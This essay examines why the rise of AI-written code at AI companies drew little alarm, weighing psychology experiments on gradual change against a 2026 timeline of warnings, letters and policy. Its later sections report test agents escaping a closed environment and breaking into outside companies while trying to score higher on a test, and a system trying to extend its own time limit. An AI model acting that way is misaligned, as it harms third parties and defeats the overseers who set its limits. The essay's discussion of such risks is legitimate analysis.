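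According to the podcast episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*, Harvard Business School found in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct, and she sued Harvard. The finding concerned papers other than the 2009 study, and she denies falsifying data. The failed replication is reason enough to give the 2009 study no weight.

Some related research looks at people's own cheating. *The Slippery-Slope Effect* (Association for Psychological Science) describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) lists gradual change among the factors that helped people slide into continuous cheating across six experiments. These results are relevant to whether a company might relax its own safety rules a little at a time, but they don't show that onlookers would fail to object.

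### Categories that stretch and shrink

People's standards can shift even when nobody is behaving badly. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Similarly, people who saw fewer threatening faces began to see neutral faces as threatening, and people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones.

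In AI coding, by contrast, impressive examples became more common. Levari and colleagues also tested an increase, with 22 students. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call a given dot blue. If people judge AI in the same way, someone who sees a new feat every month should come to count fewer of them as remarkable. Lawson's colleagues, who were barely impressed by an agent that built a C compiler, fit this pattern.

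But the effect doesn't seem to depend on how quickly the change happens. In another version of the experiment, with 37 students, Levari and colleagues reduced the share of blue dots in stages for one group and all at once for another. Both groups' standards moved by about the same amount, and the confidence interval suggests that any difference between them was less than about a third of the effect. A sudden series of AI advances might therefore have dulled people's reactions as much as a gradual one, though the researchers tested an abrupt change only for dots that became rarer.

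The results also bear on the suggestion that people should decide in advance what would alarm them. In another version of the experiment, Levari and colleagues told some students to keep their answers consistent throughout, and offered some of these students a chance at a $10 prize for doing so. Standards drifted in both groups, although less among those who could win the prize. A private resolution to stay alert might drift in the same way, whereas a written threshold, such as AI writing half of a company's merged code, would stay fixed as long as the company kept counting the same way.

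### How quickly odd weather stops being odd

The field study *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019) tracked people's standards for remarkable temperatures over years. Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They compared how much people in each county posted about the weather with how unusual the week's temperature was for that place and time of year.

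Unusual temperatures made people talk about the weather, but less so if the same county had recently had several similar years. The researchers estimated that people based their idea of normal weather mostly on the period two to eight years earlier. On that estimate, a change that would have astonished earlier generations could seem ordinary in about five years.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures continued to worsen it after people had stopped remarking on them. A drop in public comment is therefore not good evidence that people have stopped noticing or minding.

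If people judged AI tools against the same span of years, the Twitter study's result would count against the idea that changing standards kept people from raising the alarm. A programmer in early 2026 would have been comparing coding agents with the tools of 2018 to 2024, most of which could barely write a function, and should have been amazed. Standards for software may well change faster than standards for weather, because people use a coding tool every day and each season comes only once a year. But the Twitter study can't show how much faster, so we would need separate evidence.

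### Smoke in the waiting room

In the experiments described so far, people reported what they saw or thought. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether people would act. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and after a few minutes began to feed smoke through a vent in the wall. The smoke kept coming in puffs until it was hard to see across the room. The psychologists stopped the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

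- **Alone:** 18 of 24 students reported the smoke.
- **With two actors who ignored it:** 1 of 10 did.
- **In groups of three real participants:** someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups.

At least one person reported the smoke in 38% of the three-person groups. The rate would have been about 98% if each person had been as likely to report it as someone who was alone.

People in groups took about 20 seconds to notice the smoke, compared with under five for people alone, perhaps because looking around seemed rude in company. But all of them still had minutes left to act. Those who stayed silent said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each person's calm face made it easier for the others to judge the smoke safe.

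The smoke built up gradually in every version of the experiment, so pace can't explain why people alone responded differently from people in groups. Three-quarters of those who were alone got up and reported the smoke. Latané and Darley didn't test a sudden cloud, which might have got more of the groups to move. Their result does show that the presence of others can be enough to keep most people silent. On this evidence, programmers who worried privately about AI building AI might have stayed quiet because their colleagues seemed relaxed, and the same could have happened after a sudden leap.

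### When nobody knows where the line is

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied people who knew of a danger and failed to act on it. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they had students in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player began with €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips for a shared pot, buying up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the pot held too few chips at the end, every player lost €15.

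In one version, players knew that the pot had to reach 150 chips. In another, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. The table shows what each player could expect to take home if all ten gave the same amount.

| Each player gives | Chips in the pot | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | €16 | €16 |
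| Ten cheap chips | 100 | €20 | About €20 |
| Ten cheap and five expensive chips | 150 | €32.50 | About €25 |
| All 20 chips | 200 | €30 | €30 |

When the threshold is known, the group does best by contributing exactly 150 chips. If the other players have contributed their share, nobody gains by holding back, because keeping one expensive chip saves a player €1 but leaves the pot one chip short, which costs that player €15.

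When the threshold is uncertain, the group does best if everyone puts in every chip, but each player has a reason to hold back. Keeping one chip saves a player €1 and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. The player also gives up the 5 cents the chip would have paid, for a total loss of about 20 cents. The group as a whole loses about €2, most of it borne by the other nine players.

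Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, even if the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Players could propose a target for the group and announce a pledge before they contributed. In the uncertain version they still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than the targets required and gave less than they pledged. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds and found that groups often cooperated when the range was small enough.

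These players saw the danger, and their proposals suggest that they took it seriously. They failed because no single contribution clearly mattered. AI companies could be in a similar position, since a company that slowed down would bear the losses itself while everyone shared the benefit, and nobody knows how much automation of AI research is too much. Even Anthropic's numerical threshold was hard to date to within a few months.

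Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game made only one decision, so it did not test gradual change. Pace matters here only indirectly, because slow progress could keep companies longer in the range where they are unsure whether they have crossed the danger line. If AI jumped from far below any plausible danger line to far above it, nobody could claim that the line might still be ahead, but it would be too late to stay below it.

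### People who publish the figures themselves

Failure to perceive gradual change could explain why an ordinary developer missed a rise of two percentage points a week in AI's share of the code, but not why someone who had just published that share stayed silent. The staff at Anthropic and Google who compiled the figures had compared one date with another, as the pilot participant did with the photographs. At most, they could have missed the change before anyone began to count. METR's late discovery of the faster pace at Anthropic also differs from the photograph experiment, because METR was comparing dates and still found the difference hard to separate from noise.

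Failure to judge is more plausible for researchers at an AI company. They see more new feats than anyone else, so if the result with the dots carries over, their idea of what counts as remarkable should narrow the most. They also work among colleagues who see the same figures and carry on, much like the students who sat with two calm actors. Failure to act fits them even better, because players in the game with the uncertain threshold are assumed to know the odds and be able to calculate. A player in that game might say what Anthropic said, that it could not commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

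The laboratory evidence that slowness itself matters is strongest for failures to notice change, the kind of failure least likely to affect the people with the best information. For judgement, the penny-jar result did not replicate, and the dots experiment found no clear difference between staged and abrupt change. The smoke experiment and the threshold game found large failures to act, but neither varied the pace of change.

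None of these studies is about AI, and applying them to it assumes that people respond to news about software as they do to a dot, a lake or a roomful of smoke. Apart from the Twitter study, each lasted at most an hour or two. That is too short for people to forget what things used to be like, and also too short to check their impressions, argue with colleagues or organise. Most participants were students or members of the public with a few dollars or euros at stake. An AI researcher has more knowledge and far more time, but may also have a salary and shares that depend on continuing the work. These experiments can't show whether the knowledge and time would matter more than the financial interest.

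## What raised alarm in 2026, and other explanations of the earlier silence

Some events in 2026 caused real alarm about AI. They are more direct evidence than the psychology experiments on gradual change, which did not involve AI, but several possible causes were changing at once, whereas an experiment can change one at a time. The table lists the main occasions, what triggered each one and what people said they feared.

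| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of trigger | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Amodei's long essay on the risks of powerful AI | Statement | Catastrophe within a few years |
| Early February | Software companies' shares fall | Release | Agents replacing paid software |
| 7 April | Anthropic describes Claude Mythos | Announcement of a capability | Attacks on widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | Published figures | AI building its own successors |
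| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | Incident | Agents escaping control |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement, a week after the disclosure | Automated AI research |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Statement | AI building AI, and agents escaping control |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law | Statement | The same two |

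AI-written code was prominent in only one of these, the June post, and even there Anthropic used it as evidence for a larger worry.

### January to May

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Lockwood quotes a passage in which Amodei thought one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Lockwood also quotes him saying that public opinion swung every few months between disappointment and excitement while AI's abilities rose smoothly, which, if he was right, means that smooth progress doesn't keep the public calm.

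Some of the people who noticed coding agents in early 2026 were alarmed, but mainly for their jobs and investments. In early February, software shares fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do legal and other office work. That month, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reached a huge audience with an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, which compared the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 shut offices and schools. He mentioned OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, but his advice was mostly about work and money.

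The US government first reacted strongly in April, to a threat to existing computer systems. Anthropic said its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic also warned about AI building AI before its famous June post. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 7 May that the company saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development. But when Axios later listed the disclosures that had built support for a slowdown, it included Mythos in April and the June post and left out the May warning. That warning made much the same claim as the June post, but did not include its figures or its call for an option to pause.

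### "When AI builds itself"

Jack Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept" and reach lawmakers before they heard about self-improvement elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, called the post viral the day after it was published.

Google's figure of 75% in April had set off no comparable debate. Google presented it as good news at a business conference, while Anthropic presented its own figure as a step towards systems that people might not be able to control, and called for the world to have the option of slowing down. The two companies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a high share of AI-written code alarmed people mainly when someone told them what it might lead to.

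Many readers doubted Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidential paperwork for a share sale the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he didn't believe the call was genuine, and put the chance of a slowdown at zero. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in the post but also many sincere beliefs. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations argued instead that Anthropic was right to warn but had understated the risks.

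The June post drew wide coverage, but no company announced a slowdown because of it, so it was only a partial alarm if an alarm has to lead people to act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* listed the call for an option to pause third in the week's news, behind a presidential order on testing AI models and talk of the government taking stakes in AI companies.

### The breach and the employees' letter

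On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been trying to score higher on the test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training.

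"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, followed a week later. Zvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories argued that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to set the pace of automated AI development.

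The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of those he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was far too soft for a danger that some experts consider likely to destroy civilisation. Zvi agreed that it was soft, but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

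An early count gives some idea of who signed:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and its AI lab DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

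It's hard to say how much of this the breach caused. According to Nolan, it appears to have sparked widespread alarm, and one OpenAI signatory said "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources. But the letter doesn't mention the breach. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and it may well have taken more than a week to agree on a text that rival companies could all endorse. The breach may have added signatures to a letter that employees were going to publish anyway.

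The researcher David Krueger linked the two worries, telling Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI improve itself without human control unless it was clearly aligned. The breach was evidence that it wasn't, so the steady growth in automation seemed more dangerous to people already worried about AI building AI, even though the pace of that growth had not changed in July.

### Amodei's two essays

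By September the worry had spread further. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks safety concerns went mainstream after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Coxon saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

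Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons as AI's growing ability to build more advanced AI and the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one in the breach, could take over the entire internet. Stephen Downes (2026) quotes that warning in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* and doubts that Amodei's proposals would address the danger.

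Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He explained that the models of that time couldn't act as agents in any coherent way and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He changed his mind partly because agents had improved over more than two years and partly because of a single event. He dated the much faster progress to "roughly this summer", though METR later traced the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. The two statements may refer to different amounts of acceleration. Still, Amodei, who had perhaps the best view of the company's progress, became convinced most of a year after the pace began to change.

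On 30 November, twenty days after Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither possible nor desirable. The principle most closely related to AI-written code is a speed limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. This would give people time to examine each such model before it helped build its successor.

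Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the company slowed down over a gradual danger without a new shock, although his September essay and the summer's breach had made that easier. One reason for caution about such promises is that, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully kept their commitment to give outside evaluators the access that employees have.

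### What governments did

Officials responded mostly to AI's ability to hack computers. Trump's June order set up voluntary testing and early government access to new models. A few days later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests, including one for automated research. That summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

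After the breach, politicians began to express alarm. Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees' letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, citing the hacking of outside organisations. On 3 September, lawmakers called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They listed cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

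Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto. The US and Chinese governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House drew up a voluntary accord with AI companies. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

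### Gradual and sudden changes compared

If gradualness explains the silence, sudden changes should usually cause alarm and gradual ones usually shouldn't. The table sorts cases by how the change looked to the public.

| | Alarm followed | Little or no alarm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2022–23); Claude Mythos (April 2026); the Hugging Face breach (July 2026) | Sakana's system tries to extend its own time limit (2024); GPT-4.5 passes a Turing test (2025); OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself (February 2026) |
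| **Gradual** | Claude's growing share of Anthropic's code, after June 2026 | The same growth before June 2026; the widening permissions of coding agents |

The reaction to ChatGPT is the best evidence that AI coding caused little alarm because it arrived gradually. To AI researchers, ChatGPT was a modest advance on models that developers could already use. Most people had never tried one, so the public saw several years of progress in a few months and reacted strongly. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, and within about two weeks Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others had called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful. No laboratory paused, but the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

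The Turing test is evidence to the contrary. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a model at the same time. People picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. Alan Turing had proposed a test of this kind in 1950, and it had become perhaps the best-known milestone in AI. The result led to no open letter or pause in training.

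Someone who favors the gradual explanation could reply that this result wasn't really sudden. By 2025 people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years, so learning that one could pass for a person for five minutes didn't change what they believed. That objection is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's February 2026 statement, since companies were already using AI for similar work. It applies less well to Sakana, whose system did something people had once expected to be frightening.

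The code share appears in both gradual cells. There is no sign in the available figures that Claude's share jumped in June, so the public reaction changed for some other reason. Publication may have made the change sudden by giving outsiders measured figures for the whole rise, from low single digits to over 80%, all at once. But Google's April figure was also a large step for anyone who had seen only the previous one.

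These seven or so cases aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often sudden changes cause alarm. Historians of another kind of AI risk might choose different ones, and alarming events are easier to remember than ignored ones. The cases do show that a sudden change isn't enough to cause alarm. Whether alarm requires a sudden change depends on how one classifies the June post.

### No threshold had been crossed

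Perhaps people were quiet because they had no reason to be alarmed yet. In June Anthropic reported that Claude was still far behind skilled people at choosing what to work on. In one experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

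Anthropic also compared suggestions for the next step in real research sessions. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So people still had better judgment in the cases that mattered, and someone who knew this in early 2026 could reasonably have stayed calm. This explains the silence of well-informed people better than the gradual pace of change does, because it doesn't require them to have overlooked anything.

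In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that self-improvement in a loose sense is not new, because researchers have for years used each generation of models to help write code for the next.

But AI still hadn't crossed the strongest threshold in June or July, when Anthropic and the letter's signatories raised the alarm. They wanted the means to slow down to be ready before AI could build its successor, since it might be too late afterwards. Because AI hadn't crossed the threshold in either season, the threshold can't explain why they spoke up in the summer and not the previous winter.

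### No visible harm had occurred

The politicians who called for action after July talked about hacking, and the use of Claude to write Anthropic's code had harmed almost nobody outside the industry. Whether people were harmed also explains some reactions that the pace of change doesn't. The Turing-test result and the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement were sudden, but they hurt nobody and drew little reaction.

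The breach fits both explanations because it was sudden and harmful. A better test would be harm that built up slowly, such as a small monthly rise in the number of systems that agents damaged, but none of these cases was like that.

The lack of harm as an explanation doesn't fit the alarm of 2023, when people reacted to GPT-4 mainly because of what later models might do. The June post also came before the breach. Mythos drew a strong government response over attacks that nobody had yet carried out with it, so a believable threat of harm can be enough to raise alarm.

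### The key facts were inside companies

Outsiders couldn't react to figures they hadn't seen. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI may have passed half around the turn of the year, but the company didn't publish a measured figure until June. Before that, outsiders had only its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more. In a November statement that NDTV quotes, Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outside observers and policymakers find it hard to tell how fast progress is accelerating.

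Secrecy explains the silence of governments and the press better than gradualness does, and it fits the timing of the June reaction. It fits Google less well, since Google published the share of its code generated by AI about twice a year.

It also can't explain silence among insiders, who had the facts. Their actions also fit poorly with gradualness as an explanation. Anthropic's staff watched Claude take over their coding in smaller steps than anyone else saw, yet the company gave the June warning and its employees signed the July letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, which may explain much of that difference, but seeing the change in small steps did not stop them from speaking up.

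### Commercial and national rivalry

In the original version of their June post, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted that day, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that "commercial and geopolitical rivalries are drowning out" the dangers to humanity. A company that slows down loses customers and investors. The losses could spread well beyond that company, because about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

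Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, even if it knows its rivals have stopped. Anthropic, however, expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which means it would rather slow down with its rivals than win alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Reliable inspection could solve it, while a prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties for cheating. Inspection would still be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

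Rivalry, unlike gradualness, can explain why people who had noticed the danger did so little about it. It also gives everyone else a reason to distrust a warning. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* asks what market leader wouldn't want its competitors to stop catching up, although it judges Anthropic's leaders to be sincere.

But employees and executives spoke most openly in the second half of 2026, when rivalry was at least as strong as before, with the largest share sale in history approaching. Rivalry may even have made the letter easier to sign, because the letter asked for a response that would not require any single company to give up its lead.

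### Warnings that people didn't act on

The last explanation is that there was no silence. In 2023, two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, as Time reported. A 2025 letter against superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety. Some warnings were specifically about AI research. OpenAI described self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, and a month later Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that systems built this way could pose "extreme risks" and that preparations should start at once.

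This fits the record much better than the claim that nobody noticed. It also suggests that the silence was partly misremembered, with people who first heard the warnings in the summer of 2026 assuming there had been none before. Earlier warnings may also have made people tired of hearing them. By the time AI was writing most of the code at some companies, critics had been calling people with such worries "doomers" for years.

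This explanation leaves open why so few people acted, which any of the other explanations, including gradualness, could account for. It also doesn't help explain the case of AI-written code, since most of the earlier warnings were about future machines far more capable than a coding agent. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His own company took nearly six months after the essay to announce a delay in its next model. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown almost threefold in that period.
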